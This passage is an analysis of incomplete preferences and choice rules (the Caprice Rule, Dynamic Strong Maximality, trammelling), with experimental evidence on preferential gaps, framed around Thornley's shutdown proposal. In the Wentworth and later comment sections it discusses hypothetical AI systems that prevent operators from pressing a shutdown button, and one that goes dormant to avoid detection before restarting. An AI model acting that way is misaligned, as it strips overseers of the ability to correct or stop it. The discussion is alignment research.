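In the comments on *Why not subagents*, Thornley rewords the policy to say that the agent won't "settle on" an option worse than one it has turned down. The original said the agent wouldn't "choose" such an option. Suppose Ben has turned down a2, and someone offers him a1 with a guaranteed promotion to a3 after a month. Under the original wording, he can't choose a1, so he misses a3. The new wording lets him take a1 on the way to something better.

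The Caprice Rule is narrower. It forbids a sequence of trades if another "available" sequence leads to something better, and it doesn't cover options that used to be available. If an agent in the souring pump trades A for B and then applies the rule afresh, the only results it can still reach are B and A-, and the rule forbids neither. The rule protects the agent only if the agent applies it to the whole series of trades at the start and then sticks to a permitted course.

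On this reading, gaps don't fill one by one. Suppose a job-seeker foresees a series of offers through which she could reach any of the six jobs. The rule excludes a1, a2, b1 and b2 from the outset, because a3 and b3 are better. She is free to aim for either a3 or b3, and the order of the offers makes no difference to which jobs she may end up with. If she ends up with b3, the rule doesn't require her to favour skydiving in a later series.

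Thornley presents the policy about past refusals as a consequence of the Caprice Rule. That is correct within a single foreseen series of choices, where any option the agent has turned down was available when it made its plan. Across an agent's whole life, the policy is stricter than the rule. Thornley doesn't specify which of these cases he intends, but his concession about a "wide array" of refused options makes most sense if the agent's memory is long.

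An agent with a short memory can still suffer a loss that is spread over two series of choices. Suppose a job-seeker swaps a2 for b1 in spring and expects no more offers. In autumn, someone offers her a1 in exchange for b1. If she has cleared her record since spring, she may accept, and the two swaps together make a souring pump. A lifelong record would prevent this, but the longer she keeps a record, the more it restricts her other choices.

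*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* argues for long memory. Petersen treats any later set of offers as a continuation of the earlier one, so an agent doesn't get a fresh start when a series ends. To cover offers that the agent hadn't imagined, he extends his rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, to Global-DSM. Under Global-DSM, an agent never picks something if it knew earlier that it could have had something better. He accepts that an agent following this rule will sometimes have to take one of two options that it doesn't rank.

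However, a lifelong record can also restrict choices when there is no loss to prevent. Barring Ben from an option makes sense when each choice replaces the last and he ends up with only one thing, but meals don't replace one another. Suppose someone has curry on Monday instead of a large pizza, and on Tuesday can have noodles or a small pizza. If she follows the policy literally, she must refuse the small pizza because she turned down a larger one the day before. But she has already eaten the curry, and a week with curry and a small pizza isn't clearly worse than any other week she could have had.

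Ben's jobs are partly like meals, since he had already worked in b1 for some time when he took a3. An agent that wants to avoid losses and keep as many gaps as possible could therefore limit its record to options that replace one another. For example, it could remember which house it gave up for its present one, but forget what it ordered for lunch. It would still close some gaps, but only where closing them prevents a loss.

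### When both options are off limits

After his second choice, Ben has barred both jobs in two of the pairs. If he is offered only the jobs in one of those pairs, he can't follow his policy.

Thornley's test for functional completeness counts these pairs as closed, since Ben has turned down something better than at least one job in each. But his policy doesn't settle which job to take. An agent acts as if its preferences were complete only if it has barred exactly one option in each pair, or has a further rule for the pairs where it has barred both.

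An agent that can always keep what it has never faces this problem. Suppose Ben has a job he hasn't barred, and someone offers him another. If he keeps his job, it can't be worse than the offer, because under the policy he would have accepted a better one. If he accepts, the new job can't be worse than the old one or anything else he has turned down. Either way, he still has a job he hasn't barred. The problem arises only if he loses his job, for example because his employer closes, and has to choose from whatever is left.

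*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* discusses an agent in a similar position, which discovers new options partway through and must then choose among options that are all worse than something it could have had. Petersen says this needn't count against the agent's rule, since the agent may just be unlucky. Agents with complete preferences can also discover too late that the best option is gone. In his example, though, complete preferences would have prevented the trouble because they would have been transitive. He therefore assumes transitivity when he deals with unforeseen options, although his main theorems don't need it.

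The simplest repair is for Ben to ignore his bars whenever they exclude every option, and to go by his original preferences instead. He then takes b2 when the choice is between b1 and b2, but may take either when it is between a1 and b2, just as he could before he had made any choices. With this repair, some of the gaps that memory had closed reopen as his record of past choices grows.

Ben could instead obey only his most recent bar. He barred a1 first and b2 later, so he would take a1. This would settle the choice between a1 and b2, but both are worse than jobs he turned down, since a1 is worse than a2 and b2 is worse than b3. He gets a dominated result either way, so the reason for having a record doesn't help him choose.

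Petersen's rule, Global-DSM, reduces the problem by leaving some missed opportunities out of the record. Suppose an agent declines a job and only later learns that it would have led to a much better one. The rule ignores the better job because the agent never took the job that led to it. Petersen points out that if the rule counted such options, it would sometimes leave the agent with no permissible choice, and that the same would be true of an agent with complete preferences.

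### Avoiding an option without disliking it

After his first choice, Ben will reliably take b1 over a1. The commenter would say he has acquired a preference. In his later replies on *Why not subagents*, Thornley says that the agent's past plan serves only as a tiebreaker, and that the agent would have no preference if it faced the same choice "ex nihilo", with no history.

This seems to conflict with Thornley's earlier reply, in which he agreed that the rule modifies the agent's preferences over time. The word "functionally" suggests a way to reconcile the two, since an agent's choices can become as predictable as those of an agent with complete preferences while its attitudes stay the same. But someone who defines preference by choice will say that completion means nothing more than this change in the agent's choices. They can add that an agent with a lifelong memory never faces the choice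 without a history, so its supposed lack of preference never affects what it does.

A gamble can show a difference without erasing the agent's memory. Suppose Ben and Rosa each have b1, and their employer is about to toss a coin. On heads they stay in b1, and on tails they move to a1. Either can pay a dollar to stay in b1 for certain.

Rosa prefers b1 to a1, so she should be willing to pay some small amount to avoid the risk. Whether she would pay a whole dollar depends on how strong her preference is, which isn't in her record.

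Ben doesn't have to pay the dollar. The gamble averages 7 on security and 6 on adventure, and the a2 he turned down scores 11 and 4. Because the gamble scores higher on adventure, it isn't worse than a2, so he hasn't barred it. It scores higher than b1 on security and lower on adventure, so he has a gap between taking the gamble and paying the dollar. He refuses to choose a1 outright, but he may accept a risk of getting it even though he could remove that risk for a dollar.

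This result depends on Ben judging the gamble as a whole, which is how Thornley applies the Caprice Rule to uncertain offers. If Ben instead refused every gamble that could result in a1, he would pay to avoid the coin toss, and it would be harder to tell him apart from Rosa.

Thornley's shutdown proposal relies on this difference. He points out that an agent following the Caprice Rule can refuse to pay to shift probability from A to B, and also from A to B+. An agent with complete preferences can't refuse both at every price. If it won't pay anything to shift probability between A and B in either direction, it is indifferent between them and should pay some small amount to make B+ more likely.

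Thornley also offers a test that involves only trades. An agent swaps A for B, swaps B back for A, and then declines to swap A for B+. He says the Caprice Rule allows this but complete preferences don't. One commenter objected that an agent that ranks A highest could make the same choices if it knew it could get A back, since nothing requires it to take the shortest route to A.

The objection is fair, but the experimenter could improve the test by charging a small fee for each swap, or by making sure that the agent doesn't expect to get A back. An agent that ranks A highest would then have no reason to give it up. An agent that follows the Caprice Rule could still swap A for B if it had a gap between A and B with the fee deducted, and it could swap back later, as long as it didn't end up with something worse than it could have had. If the agent foresaw the whole series, the rule would forbid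 paying two fees to return to A, because that is worse than keeping A. The version in which the agent doesn't expect to get A back is therefore the better test.

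## Whether a gap survives once the agent has settled on a plan

An agent that knows what offers are coming can choose a whole plan at the start and follow it, so it doesn't need a lifelong record of what it has turned down. But an observer will then see it choose predictably, much as an agent with a complete ranking would, so settling on a plan may be enough to fill in its preferential gaps.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* uses the term "trammelling concern" for the worry that an agent following Dynamic Strong Maximality (DSM) might, over enough choices, come to behave exactly like one with complete preferences. DSM is Petersen's rule against ending up with something worse than the agent knew it could have had. He defines trammelling as the shrinking, through repeated choice, of the set of options the agent is free to pick. On Petersen's account, whether this happens depends on what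 the agent knows about the choices ahead.

| The choices ahead | Can trammelling occur? | Petersen's support |
|---|---|---|
| The agent knows them, or has probabilities for them | No | Informal argument |
| Unforeseen, but with no new options or chance events | No | Proof |
| Unforeseen, with new options but no chance events | Yes, within a limit | Proof |
| Unforeseen, with chance events | Left open | None |

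### Choosing a whole plan

Petersen and Eric Chen base their argument for foreseen choices on Bradley's distinction between the choices an agent's preferences permit, the choices they require, and the choice the agent actually makes. An agent that may take either of two options still has to take one, and doing so doesn't show that its preferences ruled out the other.

One example is a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water. It stands five metres from a bale of hay and five metres from a bucket of water, in different directions. Once the mule starts walking towards the water, we can predict that it will end up there. That doesn't mean it prefers the water, since it could just as well have set off towards the hay.

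A harder case arises when the plan leads to a second choice between options that the agent doesn't rank. Suppose the mule's original bale of hay is to the east, and the path west leads to a fork with the water on one branch and a smaller bale on the other. The mule prefers the original bale to the smaller one but doesn't rank either against the water, and it can see the whole layout before it sets off. This is the single-souring pump, with the original bale as A, the water as B and the smaller bale as A-.

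If the mule goes west, DSM requires it to take the water, because the smaller bale is worse than the one it could have had. An observer at the fork might conclude that the mule now prefers water to the smaller bale, but Petersen and Chen reply that the smaller bale was never an acceptable destination. The mule was free to aim for the original bale or the water, and by going west it picked the water. Nothing on the way removed an option it had been free to aim for.

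The argument also applies to offers that arrive after the agent has apparently finished. If the agent gave some probability to an event, such as someone turning up with another bale, its plan already included a response. The plan restricts which outcome the agent ends up with but not the trades it makes along the way, so an agent that picks A over B today may still swap A for B tomorrow.

A commenter asked whether Petersen had a proof for foreseen choices. Petersen replied that anyone who doubts the informal argument can adapt his theorems about unforeseen choices.

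### Forks the agent did not foresee

An agent can't plan for a choice it has never considered. Suppose now that the mule knows only about the original bale and the water. It heads west for the water and comes to a fork it didn't know about. One branch leads to the water and the other to some hay.

| The other branch leads to | May the mule take it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The original bale | Yes | It was acceptable at the start |
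| A larger bale | Yes | The mule has passed up nothing better |
| A smaller bale | No | The mule has passed up the original bale |

The first row illustrates Petersen's theorem about fixed options. If there are no chance events and the unforeseen choices contain only options the agent already knew it could reach, the agent may still choose any option that was acceptable at the start and is still available. The proof uses the fact that removing other options from a menu never makes an acceptable option unacceptable.

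The third row is a case of trammelling. If the mule had started at this fork and known of no other hay, it could have taken either branch. Instead it first chose between the original bale and the water, and then between the water and the smaller bale. Global-DSM, the version of the rule for unforeseen choices, takes both decisions into account and requires the mule to choose the water. The mule still has a gap between the water and the smaller bale, but the rule no longer allows it to pick the smaller bale.

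The mule does the same thing at this fork as it did when it could see the fork from the start. Petersen counts only the unforeseen case as trammelling, because only that case has a separate earlier decision restricting a choice that would otherwise have been free. That definition is reasonable, but it can't reassure someone who cares only about what the mule does at the fork.

### How many choices stay free

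Petersen's next two theorems limit how far trammelling can go when new options appear. Both assume transitive preferences and no chance events. According to the first, an agent stays free to choose among the available options if it doesn't rank any of them against each other and prefers no other option, available or not, to any of them.

The second theorem gives a minimum number of options that stay free, however many unforeseen choices the agent faces. That minimum is the number of comparability classes, which are groups of options that the agent ranks against one another but not against anything outside the group. Hay would be one class and water another.

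This is because Global-DSM never rules out the best option in each class. It rules out an option only if the agent could have had something better. Nothing is better than the best bale, since no other hay is better and the mule doesn't rank hay against water, so no history of choices can rule that bale out. The same is true of the best bucket of water, so whenever both are on offer, the mule may take either.

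Petersen calls this an upper bound on trammelling, but it still allows most gaps to close. Suppose hay and water each come in ten grades, which makes 100 gaps. The theorem guarantees only that the gap between the best hay and the best water stays open. If the mule passes up the best hay on one occasion and the best water on another, each of the other 99 pairs contains at least one option it may no longer take. Whether this happens depends on the order of the offers.

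The guarantee also assumes that each class has a best option. If there is always a larger bale, the mule may already have passed up a better bale than the one it is offered, so no particular bale is safe.

The second theorem also assumes that comparability is transitive, meaning that if the agent can compare X with Y and Y with Z, it can also compare X with Z. The job-seeker in the career example violates this assumption. She can compare accounting at its original salary with accounting after a $60,000 raise, and the better-paid accounting job with skydiving, which she likes less, but she can't compare the original accounting job with skydiving. Her options therefore don't sort into separate classes, and the second theorem doesn't apply. The first theorem still applies, but if she prefers the better-paid accounting job to everything else, it protects only that job and no gap.

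Petersen's counting theorem therefore suits preferential gaps that no improvement to either option could close. He suggests thinking of each option as a category and an amount, with options comparable only if their categories match. A large enough improvement could probably close many of the gaps in human preferences. But a designer could try to build an agent whose gaps no improvement could close, and Thornley's shutdown proposal relies on gaps of roughly this kind.

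### Wentworth's objection

In the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth argued that Petersen had defined trammelling in a way that made his results unhelpful. As Wentworth understood DSM, the agent somehow picks one of the acceptable plans when it starts, then acts as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. He said this "frontloads all the trammelling", so it all happens before the first action.

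Wentworth thought it didn't matter that nobody can say in advance which plan the agent will pick. If an agent's preferences gradually became complete, we would say that its gaps had closed, even if we couldn't have predicted which preferences it would end up with.

Wentworth was thinking of an AI system with a gap between outcomes in which someone presses its shutdown button and outcomes in which nobody does. When the system starts, it picks a plan that leads to one kind of outcome or the other. If the plan leads to nobody pressing the button, the system prevents its operators from pressing it. Its freedom to have picked a different plan doesn't help them. Wentworth added that he didn't know how to solve the shutdown problem even with stable gaps, so he might be missing something.

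Petersen agreed that having several permissible plans isn't enough to make an agent accept shutdown, and said that Thornley's proposal adds further requirements. He cares about permissibility because an agent has no reason to make A more likely at the expense of B, or B at the expense of A, when both are permissible. If only A is permissible, the agent does have a reason to make A more likely, and might interfere with the button to do so.

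He also denied that an agent with a plan is acting on complete preferences. Suppose it picks B from the options A, A+ and B. If we inferred that it prefers B to A+, we might be wrong, because it could pick A+ the next time it faced the same options.

Another commenter asked for a case that no complete ranking could represent. Petersen answered with two menus, where B+ is a sweetened version of B:

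| | From A, A+ and B | From A+, B and B+ |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with gaps between A-type and B-type options | may take A+ or B | may take A+ or B+ |
| Complete ranking with A+ and B tied | may take A+ or B | must take B+ |

A complete ranking leaves the agent free to choose either A+ or B from the first menu only if it ranks them equally, and both above A. But B+ is better than B, so the ranking must also place B+ above A+. It therefore wrongly predicts that the agent will always take B+ from the second menu.

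This shows that the agent's *permissible* choices fit no complete ranking, though its actual choices may still fit one. If it chooses once from each menu, it reveals its gap only by taking B from the first and A+ from the second. No agent with complete preferences would do that, because B+ is better than B.

Global-DSM allows this revealing pattern even if the second menu is a surprise and the agent must give up B to choose from it. The agent may take A+ because it has passed up nothing better. Wentworth's description of an agent that commits to one complete ranking at the start doesn't fit this case.

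### Behaviour within a single plan

A gap is harder to detect if the agent knows every choice in advance. Petersen gives an example in which the agent first picks A or B+, then picks A+ or B, and keeps both picks. The options could be tickets for two evenings. On Friday the agent can see a play from the back row (A) or a concert from the front row (B+). On Saturday it can see a play from the front row (A+) or a concert from the back row (B). It prefers front-row seats but doesn't rank plays against concerts.

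| Friday | Saturday | Permissible? |
|---|---|---|
| Play, back row | Play, front row | Yes |
| Play, back row | Concert, back row | No |
| Concert, front row | Play, front row | Yes |
| Concert, front row | Concert, back row | Yes |

The second weekend is ruled out because the third also has one play and one concert, both with better seats. No complete ranking of individual tickets makes all three of the other weekends permissible. For example, if the agent were indifferent between Friday's back-row play and front-row concert, it would have to prefer Saturday's front-row play to the back-row concert, because it prefers the front row for both plays and concerts. It could then never choose two concerts.

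A complete ranking of whole *weekends*, however, can tie the three permissible ones for first place and put the fourth below them. This works for any set of plans that the agent considers in advance, since a complete ranking can always tie the permissible results for first place. An observer who sees only one planned series of choices therefore can't rule out complete preferences.

Petersen granted that anyone can rationalise a decision after the fact, but said the difficult task is predicting the next one. The commenter agreed that gaps help with prediction but saw no use for them in design, arguing that designers might as well build an agent with complete preferences if it could have produced the same behaviour.

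The two menus are a partial answer to this. A designer can find a complete ranking to match each menu, but no single complete ranking gives the agent the same freedom on both. So a designer who wants an agent to stay free across many situations has a reason to give it gaps. If the designer needs only one particular series of actions, complete preferences are enough.

### What revealed preferences would show

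Wentworth then noticed that he and Petersen were using "preferences" in different senses. Petersen starts with a set of preferences and applies a choice rule, DSM, to them. Wentworth meant revealed preferences, which an observer infers from the agent's choices. The two can differ because the agent's choices depend on its rule as well as on the preferences it starts with.

Petersen warned that choices often reveal little about a person's preferences, especially when the outcomes are uncertain. The choice then also depends on her beliefs, so an observer cannot infer her preferences from the choice alone.

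Wentworth suggested observing what the agent spends resources on. A safe AI system would refuse to spend resources to get its shutdown button pressed or to keep it unpressed, but would spend them to improve the outcome within each case. If the agent responded this way to enough offers of both kinds, no complete ranking could explain its behaviour.

Suppose an agent expects no further offers, and that we can measure the value of its options in dollars. It won't pay a dollar to move from A to B, or from B to A+, but it would pay five dollars to move from A to A+. If its preferences were complete, B would be worth at most a dollar more than A, and A+ at most a dollar more than B, so A+ would be worth at most two dollars more than A. Since the agent would pay five dollars for that move, its preferences can't be complete.

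Petersen broadly accepted that a useful agent that reliably allows shutdown would reveal a gap in this sense. The remaining question, which Wentworth called his main crux, was whether trammelling would close that gap in a capable agent with many opportunities to act.

Petersen was optimistic, because his theorems show that the agent stays free to choose any of the best options in each class. The theorems also apply to decisions of any size, which matters because Wentworth had complained that small examples leave out most possible trades. But Petersen had not yet combined DSM with Thornley's other principles in a formal model, so he couldn't say exactly how such an agent would behave. In a richer environment, the agent also has more chances to pass up good options, which may close more of the gaps between options that aren't the best in their class.

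The theorems also don't show that the agent will vary its choices. Petersen says that an agent free to take X or Y might always choose X, always choose Y or switch between them. He calls such a choice "arbitrary", which he admits is a little misleading, but he means only that the rule leaves several options open. An agent that took X every time out of habit would satisfy the theorem, yet an observer could easily mistake the habit for a preference. Asking the agent to pay to keep X helps here too, because habit gives it no reason to pay.

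### Crossing a gap to reach something better

Another commenter argued that foresight itself makes an agent trade between options it has no preference between. In the single-sweetening pump, an agent that follows DSM and knows that B leads to A+ has to trade A for B, even though it doesn't prefer B to A.

The commenter had hoped that an agent with gaps would try to improve its position only within its current class of outcomes, but this agent deliberately moves itself into another. An AI system might likewise arrange to be inactive for a while to avoid detection, after setting things up so that it restarts in better circumstances.

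Petersen answered that DSM lets the agent end up with either A+ or B, and that because neither is mandatory, the agent has no reason to shift probability from one to the other. The commenter replied that the agent still has to make the first trade, and that the prospect of A+ makes it reliably choose one unranked option over another.

The first trade is forced because B leads to A+, which the agent already preferred to A. That doesn't show that the gap between A and B has closed. Even an agent that ranked A above B would take B to reach A+, so an observer can't infer from the trade how the agent ranks the two. If someone withdraws the offer of A+ before the agent trades, the agent is again free to keep A or take B.

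The commenter's point is more serious for an agent that is supposed never to accept a loss to cross a gap. Suppose the job-seeker can swap accounting for skydiving, and then skydiving for the sweetened accounting job. Suppose also that the first swap lowers the score on each function by half a point.

| Course | Security | Adventure |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the accounting job | 10 | 3 |
| Pay, and stay in skydiving | 3.5 | 8.5 |
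| Pay, and go on to the better accounting job | 10.5 | 3.5 |

The third course beats the first on both functions, so DSM requires the agent to pay to leave accounting for skydiving. A gap between two outcomes therefore doesn't stop an agent from paying to move between them when one is only a step toward something else. To prevent that, a designer would have to define the options as whole histories and make sure the agent never prefers a history in which it interferes with the button. Petersen's theorems don't provide this, and he refers to Thornley's additional requirements for it.

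The commenter also considered an agent that uses its starting point to break ties. If it starts with A, it goes through B to A+, and if it starts with B, it stays there, so it always finishes in the class where it began. But if it starts with its button unpressed, it will look for the best outcome in which the button stays unpressed, and may stop people from pressing it.

### Precommitment under another name

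Wentworth also suspected that his contract argument still applied, though he hadn't worked out the mathematics. He thought that if subagents would trade with each other to act as if their preferences were more complete, a single agent with the same gaps should precommit to act that way. Petersen replied that his no-loss theorems rule this out. He argued that an agent would precommit only if it preferred the result to what it would get otherwise, and that no such improvement is available to an agent that follows DSM. He asked Wentworth for an example.

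The commenter who raised the sweetening pump thought this missed the objection. In the commenter's view, a DSM agent gains nothing from a contract because it already behaves as the contract would require.

The pizza example partly supports the commenter, since a no-loss rule applied to complete policies achieves some of what the contract does. But the rule leaves John and David several acceptable policies, whereas a contract commits them to one. Petersen makes a similar point about an agent that may take X or Y. It can take X every time, which we wouldn't expect if one subagent wanted X, another wanted Y, and they had negotiated a share for each.

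Petersen adds that his results don't depend on subagents, since a single agent can have incomplete preferences. But he accepts that collusion looks like the main initial obstacle to building an agent with preferential gaps out of subagents.

### What each side has established

Neither side has shown what happens to the agent's attitudes. DSM never requires an agent to adopt a new preference, and Wentworth's argument doesn't depend on such a requirement. But Petersen's theorems about uncertain choices assume that preferences stay the same over time, so the theorems can't be evidence that gaps would survive training, reflection or deliberate self-modification.

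Wentworth is more convincing about reliable choice within a plan. Once the mule has gone west, it will take the water over the smaller bale every time, whether or not we call that trammelling. His stronger claim, that the agent acts from then on as if its preferences were complete, doesn't follow. Petersen has shown that under his assumptions the rule never forces a choice between the best options of different classes, though not that an agent will use that freedom.

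Wentworth is right that the agent's choices in any single planned series fit some complete ranking, but that is the weakest sense in which a gap can be filled. Petersen has shown that no complete ranking permits the same choices across different menus. An observer would still need to see the agent choose from several menus, or refuse to pay for certain changes, before concluding that it has a gap.

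### Unforeseen choices with uncertain results

For lack of time, Petersen left out cases that combine unforeseen choices with chance events. He suspects that including them wouldn't change his main conclusions. The omission matters because most surprises have uncertain results. Someone who gets an unexpected job offer, for instance, doesn't know how the job will turn out.

The counting theorem can't carry over unchanged, because gambles can break up the comparability classes. Suppose the only options are accounting (10 on security, 3 on adventure), better-paid accounting (11 and 4) and skydiving (4 and 9). The two accounting jobs form one class and skydiving forms another. Now add a gamble with a 99% chance of the better-paid accounting job and a 1% chance of skydiving. It averages 10.93 on security and 4.05 on adventure.

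The agent prefers this gamble to the original accounting job, since the gamble scores higher on both functions. But the agent has a gap between the gamble and the better-paid job, which scores slightly higher than the gamble on security and slightly lower on adventure. The original job is therefore comparable with two options that aren't comparable with each other, so the theorem's assumption fails. An agent that unexpectedly meets such gambles may still have many free choices, but Petersen's theorem no longer gives a minimum number.

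## What experiments on people show

Petersen's theorems describe what an agent with gaps is free to do, but only experiments can show whether people have gaps and whether choosing fills them in. Economists have mostly tried to measure gaps, while psychologists have studied how choosing changes what people like.

Gaps are hard to measure because most experiments make people choose, and a forced choice doesn't show that someone preferred what she took.

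### Letting people answer "I don't know"

In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) asked 639 people online to compare pairs of gambles whose payoffs depended on whether a dictionary's "word of the day" three days later would be a verb. For example, one gamble paid $2 for a verb and $14 otherwise, and another paid $11 for a verb and $9 otherwise. Each person compared 50 pairs. For each pair, they could rank either gamble higher, rank the two exactly the same, or say they didn't know how they ranked them. They also compared the same 50 pairs under a rule that they had to rank one gamble higher.

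To encourage honest answers, the experimenters told people that an algorithm would learn from their answers and then choose a gamble for them from a pair they hadn't seen. The algorithm would ignore any pair they said they couldn't rank, so they had a reason to report clear preferences and leave out unclear ones. The experimenters didn't toss a coin after every "I don't know" because someone who enjoys coin tosses might have given that answer for fun.

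About 39% of people said "I don't know" at least once, and those who did said it for an average of 3.3 pairs out of 50. Across all comparisons, people gave this answer only about 3% of the time.

Participants seem to have understood the difference between a gap and a tie. When Nielsen and Rigotti asked them to compare a gamble with itself, 93% ranked the two the same and fewer than 1% said they didn't know. Participants also tended to report ties between gambles with similar payoffs and gaps between gambles with very different payoffs. This fits the career example, in which the two jobs are good in different ways.

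The experiment included a check that resembles the sweetening test. When participants couldn't rank one gamble against another, the researchers looked at how they ranked the second against gambles that paid more than the first in both cases. Of the strict preferences in these comparisons, 87% favoured the improved gamble, as theory predicts. But the figure was 89% when participants had originally reported a tie, so the check doesn't distinguish gaps from ties. It also counts only strict preferences, so it would miss a gap that remained after the sweetening, which a participant would report as a second "I don't know".

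Uncertainty about the odds explains little of the result. About 47% of people were unsure how likely a verb was. Of these, 43% reported a gap, compared with 36% of those who were sure. When the researchers told new participants the exact odds, 37% still reported at least one gap. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that most of the gaps come from unsettled attitudes to risk. However, people could have precise attitudes to risk without knowing what they are.

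The researchers also suggest that up to 98% of people have gaps, including some they are unaware of. When people had to choose, they reversed 14% of the strict preferences they had stated, and 95% of people reversed at least one. The pairs with the most reversals were also the ones other people most often said they couldn't rank.

However, careless mistakes also produce reversals. In pairs where one gamble paid more whatever happened, people failed to report a preference for it 11% of the time, which a preferential gap can't easily explain. Someone who states 45 strict preferences, with an independent 5% chance of reversing each by mistake, has a 90% chance of at least one reversal. The 39% figure is therefore much better evidence of gaps than the 98% figure.

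### Paying not to choose

*Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) reports two laboratory experiments in which people saw menus of two to five real headsets. One group had to choose from every menu, while the other could answer "I'm not choosing now". At the end, a computer picked one menu for each person, and one in four won a headset from their menu. Winners who had deferred on that menu could choose then, but paid a fee of £1 in the first experiment and 50p in the second.

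Someone who is exactly indifferent has no reason to pay to defer, since she could choose any of the tied headsets and save the fee. Paying to defer is therefore evidence against indifference. Of the people who could defer, 35% did so at least once, and they deferred on about 12 of the 26 menus on average.

One person chose headset V from a menu of V, W and Y, and headset Z from a menu of Z, W and Y, but deferred when offered V and Z. She behaved as if she had a preferential gap between V and Z and chose only when she preferred one headset to all the others on the menu. For 81% of the people who deferred, a model of this kind fitted their choices better than a complete ranking did. This is a fairly easy test to pass, because an agent with a complete ranking never needs to defer. The model fitted the choices of only 30% of these people perfectly.

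People may also defer for other reasons. In the first experiment, they could try the headphones before their final choice, so they may have been paying for information. In the second, they got no new information, yet deferral was about as common, though they may still have wanted more time to work out what they preferred. In the first experiment, 58 people also deferred on at least one menu with a single headset, where there was nothing to compare. The researchers excluded these people from the main analysis.

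About 71% of people who could defer never contradicted themselves, compared with 57% of those who had to choose every time. Most of this difference disappeared when Costa-Gomes and colleagues corrected for the fact that people who make fewer choices also have fewer chances to contradict themselves. They subtracted the share of random choosers who would have been consistent on the same menus, which left 61% and 57%.

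Other methods give very different estimates of how many people have gaps:

| How people could show a gap | Share who did | What else might affect the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Say "I don't know" and let the experimenter choose | about 10% | People may dislike giving up the choice |
| Pay a fee to defer | 35% | People may want time or information |
| Say "I don't know" and have an algorithm ignore the pair | 39% | People may misunderstand the algorithm |
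| Choose a random mixture of the two options | 50–75% | People may like randomness |
| Say "not sure", then give a best estimate anyway | 87% | Nothing is at stake in saying "not sure" |

The 10% figure comes from experiments by Michèle Cohen and colleagues in the 1980s, the 50–75% figure from Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva, and the 87% figure from Robin Cubitt and colleagues. The experiments used different options and methods, so the table doesn't establish a single rate of incompleteness.

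Some apparent gaps may also be ties. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) let 138 people select as many pairs of gift cards as they liked from each of 50 menus. The choices of 100 people came reasonably close to a complete ranking, and 83% of those rankings included at least one tie. Some of these ties could be gaps, because someone with a gap between two pairs of gift cards might also have selected both, and Gerasimou didn't sweeten any of the options to tell the two apart.

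### What people do when they have to choose

Qiu (2015), in *Completing incomplete preferences*, proposes that people with several utility functions average over them cautiously when they have to decide, giving extra weight to the functions on which they would do badly.

Suppose someone is equally drawn to two ways of valuing a print, one of which puts it at €10 and the other at €30. She counts a loss twice as heavily as a gain of the same size. If she buys the print at price *p*, she gains 30 − *p* by one valuation and loses *p* − 10 by the other. She will therefore pay at most €16.67, the price at which 30 − *p* = 2(*p* − 10). If she owns the print, the gain and loss swap places, and she will accept no less than €23.33. At any price in between, she will neither buy nor sell. Qiu uses this to explain why people often demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it.

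Qiu also ran an experiment in which people could have €20 in a month or a smaller sum immediately. They set the probability of receiving each instead of choosing one.

| Immediate payment | Median probability given to €20 in a month |
|---|---|
| €15 or less | 100% |
| €16 | 95.5% |
| €17 | 87% |
| €18 | 65% |
| €19 | 45% |
| €20 | 0% |

Someone who maximises the expected value of one utility function would put everything on the better option, unless the two were exactly tied. If everyone had put everything on a single option, the medians couldn't have been 87% or 65%, so many people must have mixed the two.

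Some people let a random device choose for them because they like randomness, so doing this doesn't prove that they have a preferential gap. Costa-Gomes and colleagues describe an experiment by Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl in which half the participants repeatedly let a random device choose for them. About half of these people would never pay a small amount to use the device, which is consistent with a gap. About a third always would, which suggests that they wanted the randomness itself.

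In Qiu's model, a person reaches a single verdict whenever she has to act, but deciding doesn't change her utility functions, and the conflict between her valuations remains.

### Rating, choosing and rating again

In 1956, the psychologist Jack Brehm tested whether making a choice changes people's attitudes to the options. He asked people to rate a set of household goods, choose between two of them, and then rate the goods again. When the two goods had similar initial ratings, people tended to raise their rating of the one they chose and lower their rating of the one they rejected. Psychologists call this change "spreading", and the design became known as the free-choice experiment.

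The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance. People feel uncomfortable when they have rejected something attractive or chosen something with flaws, so they adjust their opinions to fit what they did. If this is right, a person can start with no clear preference and acquire one by choosing.

Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, pointed out that ratings of the chosen and rejected options would move apart even if nobody's attitudes changed, because ratings are imprecise and a choice gives further information about what the person liked all along.

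Suppose everyone truly likes one of two mugs at 8 out of 10 and the other at 6, and these attitudes never change. Half the people like mug A more, and half like mug B more. Each rating they give is one point too high or one point too low, with equal probability. The experimenter picks the people who first rated both mugs 7 and asks them to choose one.

| True liking | First ratings | Mug chosen | Average second ratings |
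|---|---|---|---|
| A 8, B 6 | A 7, B 7 | A | A 8, B 6 |
| A 6, B 8 | A 7, B 7 | B | A 6, B 8 |

Each mug's average rating across the whole group is still 7. But if the experimenter sorts the mugs into "chosen" and "rejected", the chosen mug has risen by a point and the rejected one has fallen by a point. If one person in ten picked the wrong mug by mistake, the gap between them would only shrink from 2 points to 1.6.

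Chen and Risen then ran experiments in which people rated everything twice before choosing. The ratings of the items they later chose and those they later rejected had already moved apart, so the choice couldn't have caused the change.

Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated the experiment with participants whose preferences never changed. The ratings of chosen and rejected options still moved apart, and they did so more after hard choices, where the options had similar ratings, than after easy ones. Psychologists had treated that difference as evidence for dissonance, since hard choices should cause more discomfort. The criticism that ratings can move apart without any change in preference therefore applies most strongly to hard choices, which are also the most likely to involve preferential gaps.

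Alós-Ferrer and Shi later showed in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* that Chen and Risen's theorem is incorrect as stated, although part of it can be rescued. The error doesn't vindicate the original experiments, because the mug example and the simulation don't depend on the theorem.

### Experiments that avoid the flaw

Researchers have since found several ways to separate the effect of choosing from what a choice reveals. One is to compare people who rate the items, choose, and then rate them again with people who rate them twice before choosing. The spread that comes from existing preferences should appear in both groups, so any extra spread in the first group is evidence that choosing had an effect. Another is to have people choose without knowing which item they are picking, so that the choice can't reflect their tastes. Alós-Ferrer and Shi note that ratings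 spread in these blind-choice experiments too.

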